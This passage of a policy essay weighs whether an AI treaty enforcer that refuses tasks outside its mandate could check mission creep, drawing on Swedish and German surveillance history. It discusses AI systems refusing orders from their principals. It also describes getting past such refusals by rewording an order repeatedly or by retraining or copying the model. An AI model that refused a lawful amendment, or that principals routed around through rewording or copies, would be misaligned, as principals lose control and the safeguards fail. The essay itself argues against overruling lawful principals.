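Sweden's experience gives less reason to rely on legislation. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes a 1973 terrorism law that allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected terrorists whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not safely send home, usually no more than three people a year. After Prime Minister Olof Palme was murdered in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to other people and concluded that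 further exceptions were "out of the question".

In 2007 parliament extended preventive surveillance, and the government cited the old law, which had been an exception, as evidence that the idea was not new. Naarttijärvi found the same pattern in later reforms, each of which was justified by reference to the one before.

Limits on military intelligence were loosened faster. In 2008 Sweden allowed its signals intelligence agency to tap cables crossing the border. After a public outcry, the government promised a clear line between this work and law enforcement, and the police could not tell the agency what to look for. In 2013 the police gained that power, but could not receive intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 parliament removed that limit too, because it meant the agency had to stop reporting on a terrorist plot as soon as the police opened a case. The police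 still could not use the information in criminal investigations.

Every step was lawful, and the last one sounds reasonable. The principals of an AI enforcer bound by purpose limitation could do the same. They would find that a limit obstructed some important work, and they would have the power to remove it. An ordinary majority could also repeal the German rule, which has lasted because enough politicians kept defending it.

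### An enforcer that declines

Someone has to apply a legal limit to each request, and the enforcer could do this itself. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would carry out illegal orders as readily as legal ones. Governments have always depended on officials and soldiers, some of whom refuse unlawful orders, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove this check. If a treaty limits an enforcer to stopping banned AI training, an order to do anything else is unlawful, so a law-following enforcer should refuse it.

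Microsoft published a similar idea in September 2026, in a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is evidence of what Microsoft wants rather than of how any model behaves.

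Suppose the finance minister of one treaty state tells the treaty enforcer to start calculating the computing tax. The treaty doesn't include this task, so the enforcer declines. The minister then persuades the other states to amend the treaty by the agreed procedure, and the enforcer now has to accept. If it refused a lawful amendment because it thought its mandate should stay narrow, it would be overruling the states that are supposed to control it, which would be worse than taking on a task it shouldn't have.

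Refusal therefore affects how principals add tasks but does not limit how many they add. It helps mainly by making the minister ask openly. With a human inspectorate, the request for more staff gave people a chance to object, and with an AI that refuses new tasks, the proposal to amend the treaty could do the same. How much this helps depends on the amendment procedure. Five vetoes might stop the tax, but refusal will barely delay it if the minister can change the mandate with a signature.

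J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of work that might damage the bureau, but such an AI enforcer would have no interests of its own to protect and would refuse only what its mandate excludes. One commenter on the night-watchman post thought an impartial system that would not use its surveillance for other purposes was "maybe a big deal", but doubted that a lack of technology had kept people from setting up something like it before.

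A system of this kind could have limited searches of the American camera data by requiring every officer to state who a search was for and refusing requests that the town's rules did not allow. Some officers would have lied, but an AI that processes thousands of searches might detect that a suburban department had suddenly begun looking for cars all over the country.

Refusal would also have to be very reliable. If an enforcer accepts 1% of the orders it should refuse, an official who rewords the same order 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it accepted at least once, assuming the results are independent. The enforcer could publish its refusals so that the other principals would see repeated attempts. But anyone who controls the model can retrain it or run a copy that does not refuse. A vague mandate also weakens refusal, because even an honest enforcer might interpret it as covering the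 new task.

An enforcer that was too strict might not stay that way for long. If it declined to help in an emergency because the treaty did not quite cover the case, its principals would have a good reason to widen its mandate. The Swedish government did this when a mandate's limits got in the way of counterterrorism.

### Expiry dates and separate bodies

If a task expires unless it is renewed, any power with a veto can end it by blocking renewal, whereas a veto over a task with no expiry date lets any power keep it in place by blocking its removal. Suppose five powers have accepted a task and each is independently 95% likely to agree to each renewal. The task then has a 77% chance of surviving one renewal and a 28% chance of surviving five.

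Those odds depend on the powers judging each renewal afresh, but legislatures often just postpone the expiry date. The German amendment that let the cabotage exception expire also extended the toll exemption for emission-free lorries from the end of 2025 to the middle of 2031. UN peacekeeping mandates grew for decades even though they come up for renewal regularly. Renewals could even encourage trades, because a power whose favourite task is about to expire needs the others' votes. An expiry date is probably most useful for tasks that lose their supporters but would otherwise stay in the mandate because nobody bothers to remove them.

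Principals could also commit in advance to giving certain tasks to a separate body. The German toll ban had roughly this effect. *Schlagwort*, a topic page on the news site netzpolitik.org, describes how the federal criminal police used their own plate-reading system, V-REX, to look for a gunman. They recorded 3.8 million number plates, compared them with data from about 600,000 mobile phone connections, and caught him. A government answer published by the Deutscher Bundestag adds that the police stored plate data on a local server and identified the registered keepers of 50 vehicles.

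The purpose limitation kept the toll operator out of police work, but it did not stop the police from recording millions of vehicles. They did, however, have to use separate equipment and pay for it from their own budget. A separate AI system that copied the enforcer's model and received its data feed would not require that expense, so requiring a separate system would do much less to discourage the task.
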